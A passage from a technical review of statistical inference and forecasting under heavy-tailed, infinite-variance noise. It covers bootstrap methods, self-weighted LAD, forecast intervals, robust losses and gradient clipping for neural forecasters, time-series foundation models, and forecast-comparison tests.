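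where ûₜ are the residuals and the inputs are measured from their mean. With finite variance, both sums grow like n and the ratio settles down. If the inputs and errors are independent and share an α below 2, both sums grow like n^(2/α), but each remains random because its few largest terms dominate. Kurz-Kim and Loretan show that for symmetric stable variables R² approaches

ηZ / (ηZ + 1)

Here η is the squared ratio of the scale of θx to the scale of the errors, and Z is the ratio of two independent positive stable variables with index α/2. Its distribution has a closed form:

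P(Z ≤ z) = (2/(πα))·arctan((z^(α/2) + cos(πα/2)) / sin(πα/2)) + 1 − 1/α

The median of Z is 1, so the median of R² is η/(η + 1), the value it would settle at with finite variance. But the density of R² is infinite at both 0 and 1. For η = 1, where the median R² is 0.5, the formula gives:

| α | R² below 0.25 or above 0.75 | R² below 0.1 or above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.8 | 12% | 3% |
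| 1.5 | 36% | 13% |
| 1.2 | 56% | 29% |

These percentages hold however long the record is. Two analysts with different samples from the same process could report R² values of 0.2 and 0.8 without either making a mistake. Kurz-Kim and Loretan suggest comparing R² with an estimate of η/(η + 1), which can be calculated from robust estimates of the two scales. A large gap means that a few extreme values have determined R².

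As the sample grows, R² goes to 0 if the errors have heavier tails than the inputs, even when the true slope is nonzero. With finite-variance inputs and errors with α = 1.5, a thousand times more data typically makes R² about ten times smaller. If the inputs have the heavier tails and the slope is nonzero, R² goes to 1. In a stationary one-lag autoregression, R² converges to φ² because the same innovations make up both the inputs and the errors.

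A common test for a change in the model or its variance compares the residual sums of squares from the two halves of a record. When the noise has infinite variance, the ratio of the two sums stays random however long the record is, instead of approaching 1. At a tail index of α = 1.5, one half's sum is more than twice the other's about 53% of the time, even when the model and the noise distribution are the same in both halves.

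Correct cutoffs for all these statistics exist, but they depend on α and on the balance of the tails. Looking up the cutoffs for an estimated α is risky because α is hard to estimate when it is near 2.

### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails

The bootstrap seems to avoid the problem because it needs no formula for the distribution. It draws n observations from the data with replacement, recomputes the estimate, and repeats this many times. The spread of the recomputed estimates approximates the estimate's spread across new samples.

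When the errors have infinite variance, bootstrapping the mean is unreliable because the results depend heavily on the largest observation. In a resample of size n, the number of times that observation appears has approximately a Poisson distribution with mean 1. It is missing from 37% of resamples, appears once in another 37%, twice in 18% and more often in 8%. Suppose 1,000 errors include one of 500 and the rest are ordinary, with a standard deviation of 1. The resampled means cluster tightly around 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. A new sample from the same process would have a different largest value, perhaps 80 or 3,000, but the bootstrap can't reproduce that variation because it only redraws errors from the original sample.

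More data does not fix the bootstrap for the mean, because the largest value remains comparable to the whole sum. Sohrabi and Zarepour (2015), in *Bootstrapping the Mean Vector for the Observations in the Domain of Attraction*, credit Athreya with proving in 1987 that the bootstrap distribution of the mean stays random in the limit. *Bootstrap Diagnostic Tests* (2025) notes that the same is true of a bootstrap that keeps every observation and gives each a random sign.

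A test can still be valid when the limit is random. If the errors are independent and symmetric around zero, every pattern of signs is equally likely, given their sizes. A test of whether the slope equals θ₀ in a regression without a constant can therefore compare |Σxₜuₜ|, where uₜ = yₜ − θ₀xₜ, with its values when the signs of the uₜ are changed at random. This test has the right error rate for any α and any sample size, but it depends entirely on symmetry.

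The ordinary bootstrap also works for estimates with a bounded ψ when the observations are independent, because these estimates have a normal limit at the √n rate. Sohrabi and Zarepour prove this for smooth losses and recommend the bootstrap for confidence regions for the mean. However, they assume that ψ(error) averages zero, so with skewed errors and a fixed threshold the region covers something like the Huber mean, not the mean.

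### Resampling m out of n

Drawing only m observations per resample, with m much smaller than the sample size n, reduces the influence of the largest observation. With n = 10,000 and m = 500, that observation appears in about 5% of resamples, so the largest value varies between resamples much as it would between fresh samples of 500. In theory, m must grow without limit while m/n goes to zero.

For autoregressions with stable noise, Andrews and colleagues resample residuals, because shuffling the values themselves would destroy their order in time:

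1. Fit the model by maximum likelihood and compute the residuals.
2. Draw m residuals with replacement.
3. Feed them through the fitted model to simulate a series of length m.
4. Refit the model to that series and record how far the new coefficients are from the original ones.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times.

The recorded errors come from series of length m, so they are too large for a series of length n. These estimates converge at rate n^(1/α), so multiplying the errors by (m/n)^(1/α) corrects this. That factor is 0.136 for n = 10,000, m = 500 and α = 1.5. The usual factor, √(m/n), is 0.224 and would make the interval 65% too wide. A sample mean converges at rate n^(1−1/α), so its correct factor is 0.368, and the usual factor would make its interval 39% too narrow. The m-out-of-n bootstrap therefore still needs an estimate of α, unless one resamples a ratio such as the t-statistic, which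 has a limiting distribution without rescaling.

Choosing m is difficult too. A large m brings back the problem with the ordinary bootstrap, while a small m makes the resamples too short to be informative. Sohrabi and Zarepour call the choice controversial. It is sensible to try several values and distrust the interval if it changes a lot. The method also extends beyond stationary series. *A Note on Bootstrapping M-estimates from Unstable AR(2) Process with Infinite Variance* (Sohrabi and Zarepour, 2018) proves that it works for a two-lag model with two unit roots.

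Taking the variance of the resampled estimates can still fail when the tails are extremely heavy. *CLT and Edgeworth Expansion for m-out-of-n Bootstrap Estimators of The Studentized Median* (2025) gives an example in which P(|X| > x) falls only like 1/ln x, more slowly than any power. For fixed m, the bootstrap variance of the median goes to infinity because a few resamples consist mostly of extreme values and have enormous medians. Power-law tails of any index are light enough to avoid this.

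### Standard errors for LAD

LAD estimates have a normal limit in an ordinary regression with well-behaved inputs. If the errors are independent of the inputs, the earlier variance formula gives the slope a standard error of

1 / (2f(0)·√Σ(xₜ − x̄)²)

where f(0) is the density of the errors at their median. The difficulty is that f(0) is unknown, and estimating a density at a single point means counting the residuals near it.

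The usual estimate takes two quantiles of the residuals, at levels ½ − h and ½ + h, and divides the probability between them by the distance between them:

f̂(0) = 2h / (Q(½ + h) − Q(½ − h))

A small bandwidth h leaves few residuals between the quantiles, so f̂(0) is noisy. A large h includes regions where the density is lower than at the median, which makes f̂(0) too small and the standard error too large. The common Hall–Sheather rule sets h to make 95% confidence intervals as accurate as possible, which gives h ≈ 0.97/n^(1/3) for the median.

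With 1,000 observations, h is 0.097, so the estimate uses the quantiles at levels 0.403 and 0.597. For Gaussian errors with standard deviation 1, these quantiles are about −0.246 and 0.246, and f̂(0) is 0.194/0.492 ≈ 0.395, close to the true 0.399. If the input also has standard deviation 1, the slope's standard error is 0.040, compared with 0.032 for least squares. About 194 residuals lie between the two quantiles, so f̂(0) is typically off by around 7%.

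Random weighting estimates standard errors without estimating the error density. It multiplies each observation's loss by an independent positive random number with mean 1 and variance 1, refits the model, and repeats this with new random numbers. The standard errors are estimated from the spread of the refitted coefficients. Zhu (2018), in *Statistical Inference for Autoregressive Models under Heteroscedasticity of Unknown Form*, uses the method for autoregressions whose volatility changes over time, where a single f(0) is not enough to calculate standard errors. His theory requires the errors to have slightly more than four finite moments, so it does not cover errors with infinite variance.

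### Self-weighted LAD for autoregressions

In an autoregression with infinite variance, plain LAD has no normal limit because a few extreme past values dominate the pull on the lag coefficient, Σyₜ₋₁·sign(eₜ). Ling (2005), in *Self-weighted least absolute deviation estimation for infinite variance autoregressive models*, therefore weights the observations and minimises

Σ wₜ·|yₜ − c₀ − φ₁yₜ₋₁ − … − φₚyₜ₋ₚ|

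where c₀ is the model's constant and each weight wₜ depends only on the past values yₜ₋₁, …, yₜ₋ₚ. If wₜ also depended on yₜ, it could favour errors of one sign and bias the fit. Akashi and colleagues give one of Ling's weight functions as

wₜ = 1 / (1 + c·(yₜ₋₁² + … + yₜ₋ₚ²))^(3/2)

With one lag and c = 1, a past value of 1 gets a weight of 0.35, a value of 10 gets 0.001, and a value of 1,000 gets a billionth. The product wₜ|yₜ₋₁| never exceeds 0.385/√c, so no single observation can dominate the sum. The ordinary central limit theorem then applies. For one lag and no constant, with innovations whose median is zero, the standard error is

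√(Σwₜ²yₜ₋₁²) / (2f̂(0)·Σwₜyₜ₋₁²)

Convergence is slower, at rate √n, but the forecaster gets ordinary confidence intervals and a Wald test without having to know α. The Wald statistic for one coefficient is the square of the estimate's distance from the hypothesised value, measured in standard errors. If φ̂ = 0.46 with a standard error of 0.03, the statistic for φ = 0.5 is (0.04/0.03)² ≈ 1.8. This is below the 5% cutoff of 3.84, so the test doesn't reject 0.5. Ling proves that the test can detect departures of order 1/√n from the hypothesis. Plain LAD could detect much smaller departures in long records if its limiting distribution were easier to use.

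*Weighted least absolute deviations estimation for ARMA models with infinite variance* (Pan, Wang and Yao, 2007) extends the idea to models that also include past innovations. A residual in such a model depends on the entire past of the series, so the weights must depend on more than the last p values. In the paper's simulations with relatively small samples and infinite variance, a suitably weighted estimator was more accurate than three methods related to least squares or Gaussian likelihood, and weighting reduced efficiency only slightly.

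How much weighting costs depends on c. Suppose that the variance is finite and the innovations are independent. In a one-lag model without a constant, weighting multiplies the variance of the LAD estimate by

E[w²y²]·E[y²] / (E[wy²])²

This ratio is at least 1 by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and equals 1 only if the weights are constant. For a Gaussian series with standard deviation 1, the ratio is about 1.70 with c = 1 and 1.05 with c = 0.1. Since c multiplies squared values, it has to change with the units of the series. A reasonable choice is 0.1 divided by the square of a robust estimate of the series' scale.

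Mild self-weighting can improve on plain LAD even when the variance is finite, if volatility rises after large values, as it does in many financial series. The observations that follow large values are then noisier, and the most efficient weights are inversely proportional to the current volatility. Zhu therefore goes too far in saying that self-weighted LAD is always less efficient than plain LAD when the variance is finite.

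### Skewed noise and changing volatility

Changing volatility also creates a bias if the noise has a nonzero median. If the error is σₜηₜ, where σₜ is the current volatility and the ηₜ are independent with median m, the conditional median of yₜ is the autoregressive part plus mσₜ. When σₜ depends on past values, the LAD estimates of the lag coefficients absorb some of this extra term.

She, Dai and Ling (2025), in *A Two-step Estimating Approach for Heavy-tailed AR Models*, solve this by looking for the right quantile level, τ₀, which is the probability that the noise is below zero, instead of assuming that it is ½. When volatility varies, the quantile of yₜ is exactly linear in the past values only at τ₀, where the extra term vanishes. Their procedure fits self-weighted quantile regressions across many levels and picks the level at which the signs of the residuals depend least on past values.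 The estimates have normal limits at the √n rate even if the noise has no mean, and the standard errors come from random weighting. The method cannot identify τ₀ when volatility is constant, because the quantile is then linear at every level. In that case, though, every level has the same lag coefficients and only the constant is ambiguous.

For autoregressions whose coefficients drift, Akashi and colleagues combine self-weighting with a similar bootstrap that multiplies the observations by random numbers. Their theory requires the noise to have a median of zero.

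*On a new robust method of inference for general time series models* (Wang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) uses a logistic likelihood, which behaves like a smooth version of Huber loss. Because the loss is smooth, Wald tests don't require an estimate of the innovation density at a single point. The estimates are consistent if the innovations are symmetric and have a finite mean. An outlier's influence on the forecast is bounded, but its influence on the volatility coefficients grows in proportion to the error, although the paper describes the influence of outliers as bounded. The normal limit that the tests rely on therefore requires innovations with finite variance.

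### Intervals around a forecast

A standard error measures the uncertainty in a coefficient. A forecast interval is meant to contain the next value, so it must also allow for the next innovation, which is usually the larger source of uncertainty. The textbook 95% interval is the forecast plus or minus 1.96 residual standard deviations.

When the noise has infinite variance, the width of this interval does not settle as the sample grows. For Cauchy noise with quartiles at ±1, the residual standard deviation is typically about 1.2√n. The interval is then about ±73 with 1,000 observations and ±730 with 100,000, while the range that contains 95% of the noise is ±12.7. As the interval widens, its coverage approaches 100% and it becomes less informative.

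Replacing the standard deviation with a robust estimate of scale leads to the opposite error, because 1.96 is still the multiplier for Gaussian noise. The table compares Gaussian and Cauchy noise, both with quartiles at −1 and 1.

| Coverage | Gaussian | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | ±1.0 | ±1.0 |
| 80% | ±1.9 | ±3.1 |
| 90% | ±2.4 | ±6.3 |
| 95% | ±2.9 | ±12.7 |
| 99% | ±3.8 | ±63.7 |

The 95% interval is 5.8 units wide for Gaussian noise and 25.4 for Cauchy noise. A Gaussian interval of ±2.9 would contain only 79% of Cauchy errors. Forecasters have to estimate the width from the tails of the data, or from a model of the tails, because the middle of the distribution doesn't determine it.

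**Residual quantiles.** The simplest method adds the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the residuals to the forecast. It works for any α and allows for skewness, but it assumes that the errors have the same distribution at all times and for all inputs. If volatility changes, the forecaster can rescale the residuals as in the tail check, take the quantiles, and multiply them by the current scale. With 1,000 residuals, only 25 lie beyond each endpoint, so by the earlier approximation for power-law tails, each endpoint has a standard error of about 20% for Cauchy noise and 13% at α = 1.5. If the model has many coefficients, the residuals should come from data not used in the fit, because in-sample residuals are too small.

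Forecast intervals for several steps ahead can be found by simulating many paths, with residuals drawn at random and fed through the model. Multiplying the one-step interval by √h for h steps is wrong even for a random walk when the noise is stable with α < 2, because the width then grows as h^(1/α). For ten steps and α = 1.5, the right factor is 4.6 instead of 3.2.

Quantile regression fits the 0.025 and 0.975 quantiles directly, which lets the forecast interval's width depend on the inputs. It assumes that the chosen formula describes both quantiles correctly. It also needs more data, at least 1,200 observations for a model with only two coefficients by the rule of thumb given earlier. In an autoregression with infinite variance, extreme past values complicate inference for these fits just as they do for LAD. *Weighted quantile regression for AR model with infinite variance errors* weights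 the quantile loss for this reason, and smooths it to make the computation easier.

**Conformal calibration.** This method turns any forecasting model into one with intervals. In its basic form, it sets aside some data that the model was not fitted to:

1. Fit the model to the rest of the data.
2. Compute the absolute forecast errors on the data set aside.
3. With 99 such errors, take the 95th smallest, q.
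4. Use the forecast ± q as the interval.

If the 99 errors and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the next absolute error is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it is at most q with probability 95%. This argument uses only ranks, so it holds for any α and even for a badly wrong model, although a bad model gives wide intervals. The 95% is an average over possible calibration sets. For one set of 99 errors, the true coverage is typically between 93% and 97%. A finite 95% interval needs at least 19 calibration errors. With exactly 19, q is the largest absolute error, which has infinite expected value for Cauchy noise.

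Time series often violate exchangeability. In a turbulent period, large errors follow one another, and an interval calibrated on calm months will miss several times in a row. Dividing the errors by a current estimate of scale helps here too. Another approach, proposed by Gibbs and Candès in 2021, adjusts the nominal miss rate after each outcome. With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.01, a miss lowers the nominal rate by 0.0095 and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so 19 hits cancel one miss. This keeps the long-run share of misses near 5% without any assumption about the noise, provided that the method is allowed to give an infinitely wide interval sometimes. The adjustments change the interval's width much more when tails are heavy. Starting from 5%, a single miss widens the interval by about 24% for Cauchy noise but by less than 5% for Gaussian noise.

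## Training neural forecasters with robust losses

A neural network learns through many small corrections, so the loss affects the size of each correction as well as the final model. A robust loss stops one spike from causing a huge correction. But it acts only on the errors, and extreme values can also affect the network through its inputs and the way it rescales each series.

### How one spike sets the size of a step

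Training usually works in batches. The program takes, say, 32 stretches of past data and computes the gradient of the loss for each, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. It then averages the 32 gradients and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. The step's length is the size of the average gradient times a constant, the learning rate.

For a constant added to the forecast, the gradient of the squared loss is −e, where e is the forecast error. If ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 1, the average gradient over 32 examples typically has a magnitude of about 0.18. A single error of 1,000 raises this to about 31, making the step around 175 times longer than usual. The same error contributes only 1/32, or about 0.03, to the average under absolute loss, and about 0.06 under Huber loss with δ = 2.

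Adam, a popular training algorithm, divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's usual size. With its default settings, the step containing the spike is about 14 times the usual length instead of 175 times. Momentum then keeps pushing the next few dozen steps in the spike's direction. After that, the steps are less than a fifth of their usual length because the spike has inflated the running estimate, an effect that takes a few thousand steps to wear off.

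### Clipping each gradient gives a Huber loss

A common safeguard is gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a limit c to length c and keeps its direction. For a linear forecast x·β, clipping each example's squared-loss gradient is equivalent to using Huber loss. The gradient for one example is −e·x. Its length is |e|·‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared inputs. If |e| is at most c/‖x‖, clipping changes nothing. If |e| is larger, the gradient becomes

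−c·sign(e)·x / ‖x‖

This is the gradient of Huber loss with the threshold

δ = c / ‖x‖

*Private Gradient Descent for Linear Regression* (2024), which clips gradients to limit what a model can reveal about any one person, credits the equivalence to Song and colleagues (2020). *When Momentum Helps Polyak–Ruppert Averaging* (2026) also writes it out.

Clipping is more protective than ordinary Huber loss because its threshold shrinks as the inputs grow. With a fixed δ, extreme inputs can still produce very large gradients, as *Two-Stage Robust Sparse Gradient Methods for Regression Under Heavy-Tailed Designs* (2026) also notes, whereas clipping limits the size of each example's gradient to c. Krasker and Welsch's bounded-influence estimators work on the same principle. If c is very small, nearly every example reaches the limit and the fit becomes the rescaled LAD described earlier.

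In the earlier series 5, 4, 3, 1000, 2, 2, 1, the 1000 is false and the true coefficient is 0.8. LAD and ordinary Huber loss both estimate about 0.002. Squared loss with each gradient clipped at 2 gives 0.776, because the false value appears once as a target and once as an input, and the two clipped gradients have opposite signs and cancel. In the matching series with a real shock, the same method gives 0.801.

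Clipping also changes what the model estimates. For a constant forecast the input is 1, so δ equals c and the model estimates the Huber mean. If the errors are skewed, someone who chose squared loss to estimate the mean may therefore not get it.

In a deep network, the gradient of the forecast with respect to the parameters takes the place of x. This gradient changes as the network learns, so the threshold changes too, and clipping generally no longer corresponds to any single loss. The size of each example's clipped gradient is still at most c. A related link between clipping and the loss holds in classification, but *Can gradient clipping mitigate label noise* finds that clipping alone does not protect even simple models against wrong labels.

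*Robust Stochastic Optimization via Gradient Quantile Clipping* (2023) compared these methods on corrupted data, using one example per step. Corruption strongly affected the estimators based on Huber loss. Clipping gradients at a constant limit was robust but slow to converge in linear regression. Clipping them at an adaptive limit, based on a quantile of the gradient sizes, was robust and fast.

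### Clipping the batch average

Training programs more often clip the average gradient of the whole batch than each example's gradient. Clipping the average uses less memory because the program doesn't have to store each example's gradient separately. The two methods are identical when a batch has one example, but they behave very differently with larger batches.

In the batch with one error of 1,000, the average gradient is about 31. Clipping this average at 3 cuts every example's contribution to about a tenth, including those of the 31 ordinary examples. The step is still 17 times longer than usual and still points in the spike's direction. Clipping each example's gradient at 3 before averaging reduces the spike's contribution to 3/32, or about 0.09, and leaves the ordinary examples almost unchanged.

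Batch clipping prevents a single disastrous step, which may be enough if spikes are very rare. But if 1% of examples contain a spike, about 92% of batches of 256 contain at least one.

### From likelihoods to quantile heads

A time-series foundation model is a network trained in advance on a large collection of series, so that users can apply it to new series without refitting. Its last layer, the head, turns the network's internal state into a forecast. In many early models, the head produced the parameters of a probability distribution, and training maximised the likelihood of the actual values.

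For a Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation σ, this means minimising

ln σ + (y − m)² / (2σ²)

The network may raise σ to accommodate outliers, which makes all its intervals too wide. It may also fit a quiet stretch with a very small σ, after which a modest error produces an enormous gradient. The gradient with respect to m has size |y − m|/σ², so an error of 1 gives a gradient of 10,000 when σ is 0.01.

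The likelihood of a Student's t distribution with ν degrees of freedom and scale s solves only part of the problem. For an error e, the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the centre is (ν + 1)e/(νs² + e²), which falls back towards zero for very large errors. But the gradient's maximum is (ν + 1)/(2√ν·s), which grows without bound as s approaches zero.

Nixtla, a forecasting software company, gives a small example of the first problem. It adds artificial outliers to a monthly series of airline passengers and trains the same type of network twice, once with a Gaussian likelihood and once with a Huber version of quantile loss. Over the 12 test months, the average percentage error was 14.0% with the Gaussian likelihood and 3.5% with the robust loss. For the first month, when there were actually 417,000 passengers, the Gaussian 80% interval ran from −124,000 to 905,000 and the robust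 one from 401,000 to 432,000. The robust intervals contained 9 of the 12 actual values. The example covers one series and one test year, and it doesn't separate the effect of the Huber part from that of the quantile part.

In *Moirai 2.0*, Liu, Aksu and colleagues (2025) replaced the mixture of distributions in Salesforce's first Moirai model with nine quantiles, at levels 0.1 to 0.9, and trained on the average quantile loss. They argue that likelihood training can make variances collapse or explode and gradients unstable when there are outliers. They also found the mixture complicated and less effective in practice, and they note that some users need a particular quantile, such as 0.9 for planning capacity.

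The table shows how accuracy changed with each added feature. MASE measures the absolute error of the central forecast, and CRPS measures the quality of the whole predicted distribution. Both are relative to a forecast that repeats the last season, and lower is better.

| Version | MASE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Moirai 1.0, small | 0.946 | 0.650 |
| New architecture (decoder-only) | 0.929 | 0.647 |
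| New training data | 0.850 | 0.580 |
| Quantile loss | 0.744 | 0.553 |
| New way of extending forecasts | 0.736 | 0.533 |
| Random masking of inputs | 0.772 | 0.560 |
| Several steps predicted at once | 0.739 | 0.527 |
| New output layer (Moirai 2.0) | 0.728 | 0.516 |

The quantile step changed only the loss and the matching outputs, so it tests the loss directly. It lowered MASE by 12% and CRPS by 5%. Liu and colleagues call it the largest single improvement, which is true for MASE, but the new training data improved CRPS more. In their abstract, they instead credit most of the improvement to the new architecture and the new way of extending forecasts. In the table, those two steps account for only 12% of the total fall in MASE, compared with 49% for the quantile loss.

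The new loss trains the model on almost exactly what the benchmark measures, because the median minimises absolute error and CRPS is roughly an average of quantile losses. The gain therefore doesn't necessarily come from better handling of outliers.

The first version of Toto, a model from the monitoring company Datadog, used a mixture of Student's t distributions. *Toto 2.0* (Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues, 2026) reports that this became numerically unstable with larger models and more varied data. It broke down when the network's internal values were large, and the variance term made it diverge when predictions approached zero. The new version instead predicts nine quantiles, from 0.1 to 0.9.

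Toto 2.0 ranked first among foundation models on three benchmarks, but we can't tell how much the loss contributed. Khwaja and colleagues also changed the training algorithm, training data, input scaling and how the model predicts several steps ahead, and they did not test the loss separately. The main argument for quantile loss here is that training remained stable in models of up to 2.5 billion parameters.

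Quantile loss made the choice of training algorithm more important. Its gradient gives the direction of an update but not its size. Khwaja and colleagues suggest that this is why AdamW, a variant of Adam, worked less well, and they use the NorMuon algorithm for most of the network. They still clip gradients at 7.0, even with this robust loss.

Quantile heads are now standard among the leading models, according to Khwaja and colleagues. Yehya, Pantea and colleagues (2026) even gave the original Toto design one for their experiments in *Investigating the effects of the patch size in Time Series Foundation Models*. Exceptions include Sundial, which learns a full distribution with a flow-based loss, and TimesFM 2.0, which combines quantile loss with squared loss, whose gradient grows with the size of the error.

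### Calibration and rare events

A set of quantiles is well calibrated if 10% of outcomes fall below the 0.1-quantile, 20% below the 0.2-quantile, and so on. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) measured the average gap between these nominal shares and the actual ones for five foundation models, including Moirai 2.0 and Chronos-Bolt. They compared these models with N-BEATS, a neural network trained on each dataset, and ARIMA, a classical model that extends autoregressions. The table gives the gaps in percentage points.

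| Data | Foundation models | N-BEATS | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online reviews | 1.2–1.5 | 6.1 | 17.6 |
| Shop sales | 3.1–5.2 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Blood glucose | 3.1–5.0 | 9.2 | 14.1 |
| Heart rate | 4.8–7.7 | 12.1 | 20.4 |
| Crime reports | 1.4–3.5 | 10.3 | 16.8 |
| Patents | 15.4–25.9 | 24.2 | 24.7 |

The ARIMA column is doubtful. ARIMA's assumptions hold exactly on artificial Gaussian noise, but its intervals there were about twice as wide as they should have been, which suggests the study computed them incorrectly.

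Adler and colleagues also trained new heads on top of the existing trained networks, which they kept fixed. Quantile, Student's t and mixture heads were about equally well calibrated, and only the Gaussian head was clearly worse, with intervals that were too wide. So quantile loss has no special advantage in calibration over a flexible distribution. This is consistent with the instability seen with Toto, which arose while training a whole network rather than just a head.

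Adler and colleagues tested the tails only at the 0.1 and 0.9 quantile levels. Models with no general bias towards wide or narrow intervals did well at these levels, while YingLong, whose intervals were too narrow, did worse. They leave more extreme levels, such as 0.001 and 0.999, to future work.

For heavy-tailed noise those are the levels that matter, and nine quantiles from 0.1 to 0.9 contain no information about them. To get from the 0.9-quantile of the error to the 0.999-quantile, one has to multiply by 2.4 if the noise is Gaussian. If it follows a power law beyond the 0.9-quantile, the factor is

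100^(1/α)

which is 4.6 for α = 3 and 21.5 for α = 1.5. A forecaster can estimate α from the model's own past errors with the Hill estimator. With 100 errors beyond the 0.9-quantile and an estimate of 1.5, one standard error either way gives a factor between about 16 and 29.

The training loss can include a 0.999 quantile level, but a random batch of 256 values has a 77% chance of containing nothing above that quantile. The network would learn the quantile from rare corrections, so it would need a very large amount of data.

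### Forecasts that settle in the middle

Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, compared models trained with different losses on a series that takes only the values 0 and 1. They started with a regular pattern, five steps at each value, and randomly flipped more and more of the values until the series was completely random. They repeated this 100 times and measured how far each forecast was from 0 or 1, whichever was closer.

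When the pattern was regular, all the models forecast it well. As it became random, TimesFM moved towards the mean, ½, because of its squared loss. Chronos-Bolt, trained with quantile loss, moved towards the median. For a fair coin, any number from 0 to 1 is a median, and the model's forecasts tended to be nearer the middle. The original Chronos, which sorts values into bins and predicts a probability for each bin, kept forecasting either 0 or 1.

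This matters if a user wants a realistic path, since a series of medians can be much smoother than anything that actually happens. It matters less if the user looks at all nine quantiles. For the fair coin, the correct quantiles are 0 up to level 0.4 and 1 from level 0.6, so they show both outcomes. The pull towards the middle can also help by keeping a model from forecasting random spikes. When Yu and colleagues added rare random spikes to a sine wave, Chronos sometimes forecast a spike, while Chronos-Bolt generally didn't.

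### Outliers in the context

Training with quantile loss doesn't protect a model from outliers in its context, the past values it reads before forecasting. In the RobustTSF tests, these outliers did the most harm when they were recent.

Yu and colleagues added outliers to a sine wave and measured the squared error of the forecasts over 30 repetitions. In one test they made a fixed number of outliers larger, and in the other they added more outliers of similar size. Chronos-Bolt's forecasts got steadily worse as the outliers grew. It converts values into internal vectors whose length increases with the value, so a large outlier dominates the whole context. Chronos did better when the outliers were few and fairly small, because its bins reduce their apparent size. But its errors varied more because it sometimes treated an outlier as part of the pattern and forecast another one.

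Patch size, the number of successive values the model groups together, also mattered. A version of Chronos-Bolt that read one value at a time was more accurate than one that read 16 at a time when there were no outliers, but less accurate when there were many, because the larger patches smoothed the outliers out. These tests used a sine wave, which is an easy series, and the size of the effects could be quite different on real data.

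### How normalisation lets outliers back in

Foundation models have to handle series of very different scales, so most first subtract each series' mean and divide by its standard deviation. Both are least-squares quantities, and the model computes them before applying any loss.

Suppose a context has 512 values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and one of them becomes 1,000. The mean rises to about 2 and the standard deviation to about 44. After normalisation, the other values have a standard deviation of only 0.023, so the pattern the model should continue has almost disappeared. A small error of 0.05 in the normalised forecast is an error of 2.2 in the original units. If training measures the loss in normalised units, an ordinary error in this series contributes about 1/44 as much to quantile loss as it did before the outlier, and about 1/1,950 as much to squared loss.

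A longer context doesn't solve the problem if the noise has infinite variance.

Several models try to limit the damage with the function arcsinh(z) = ln(z + √(z² + 1)), which is close to z for small values and grows only logarithmically for large ones. Yehya and colleagues apply it in their encoder models as

arcsinh((x − μ) / σ)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation. In the example, this reduces the spike from 22.6 to 3.8, so it no longer dominates the inputs. But the ordinary values stay at 0.023, because the division by σ came first. Toto 2.0 also adds arcsinh to its scaling. The function works well with quantile loss, since converting a quantile back to the original units gives the right quantile, which is not true of a mean.

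Moirai 2.0 takes the mean and standard deviation from the first 30% of each training series. To keep training stable, Liu and colleagues discard series whose remaining 70% differs too much from that first part. This removes many of the extreme cases that a robust loss should handle, along with real jumps that the model could have learned from. A spike in the first 30% instead inflates the standard deviation and makes later extremes look normal.

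A more direct remedy is to subtract the median and divide by 1.4826 times the MAD before applying arcsinh. The ordinary values in the example then keep a standard deviation of about 1, and the spike becomes 7.6. If the MAD is zero, the average distance from the median is a reasonable substitute. The spike raises this average from 0.8 to only about 2.7 in the example, and the average converges as the record gets longer whenever α is above 1.

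## Comparing the forecasts on held-out data

The usual test score, root mean squared error (RMSE), is closely related to the standard deviation that distorts a network's inputs. It is the square root of the average squared forecast error on held-out data. If the errors have infinite variance, that average does not settle at a finite value as the test set grows, so the score can be as unreliable as a least-squares fit.

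### How one spike can decide the ranking

Like the sample variance, the average of n squared errors grows like n^(2/α − 1) when α is below 2. At α = 1.5, using ten times as much test data typically multiplies the average squared error by 2.15 and the RMSE by 1.47. A model tested on a year of data therefore tends to have an RMSE about 50% higher than the same model tested on a month.

A longer test doesn't reduce the largest error's share of the total squared error either. At α = 1.5, the sum of the squared errors is on average only about four times the largest one, however long the test is.

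Suppose forecast A is 10 and forecast B is 11 in an hour when the actual value is 1,000. Both forecasts miss the spike, but A's squared error is 980,100 and B's is 978,121, so B's is lower by 1,979 because its forecast was one unit higher. Even if A's squared error averages 1 lower than B's over 1,000 ordinary hours, B still has the lower total. Under absolute error, the spike favors B by only 1.

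### The Diebold–Mariano test

In 1995 Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed what is now the standard test of whether two forecasts are equally accurate. It uses the loss differences dₜ = L(e₁ₜ) − L(e₂ₜ), where L is the chosen loss and e₁ₜ and e₂ₜ are the errors of the two forecasts. The statistic is

DM = d̄ / (σ̂/√n)

where d̄ is the average difference and σ̂² estimates its long-run variance, which includes the correlation between differences at nearby times. With 400 days, an average difference of 0.5 and σ̂ = 4, the statistic is 2.5. This is beyond ±1.96, so the test rejects equal accuracy at the 5% level.

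*Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) lists the assumptions: the differences must be stationary and only weakly dependent over time, their long-run variance must be finite, and their average must follow a central limit theorem. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) notes that even ideal k-step-ahead forecasts can have errors that are correlated up to k − 1 steps apart, which σ̂² has to allow for.

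Whether the variance is finite depends on the loss and on the forecasts. If both forecasts stay within a fixed range, the difference between their squared errors is linear in the outcome, so it has the same tail index α as the outcome. But forecasts often follow extreme values. For the autoregression yₜ = 0.5yₜ₋₁ + eₜ, compare the correct forecast, 0.5yₜ₋₁, with a constant forecast of zero. The constant forecast's squared error is larger by

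yₜ² − eₜ² = 0.25yₜ₋₁² + yₜ₋₁eₜ

The squared term has a tail index of α/2, so the test needs α above 4. With absolute error, the difference in loss can't exceed the gap between the forecasts, 0.5|yₜ₋₁|, so α above 2 is enough.

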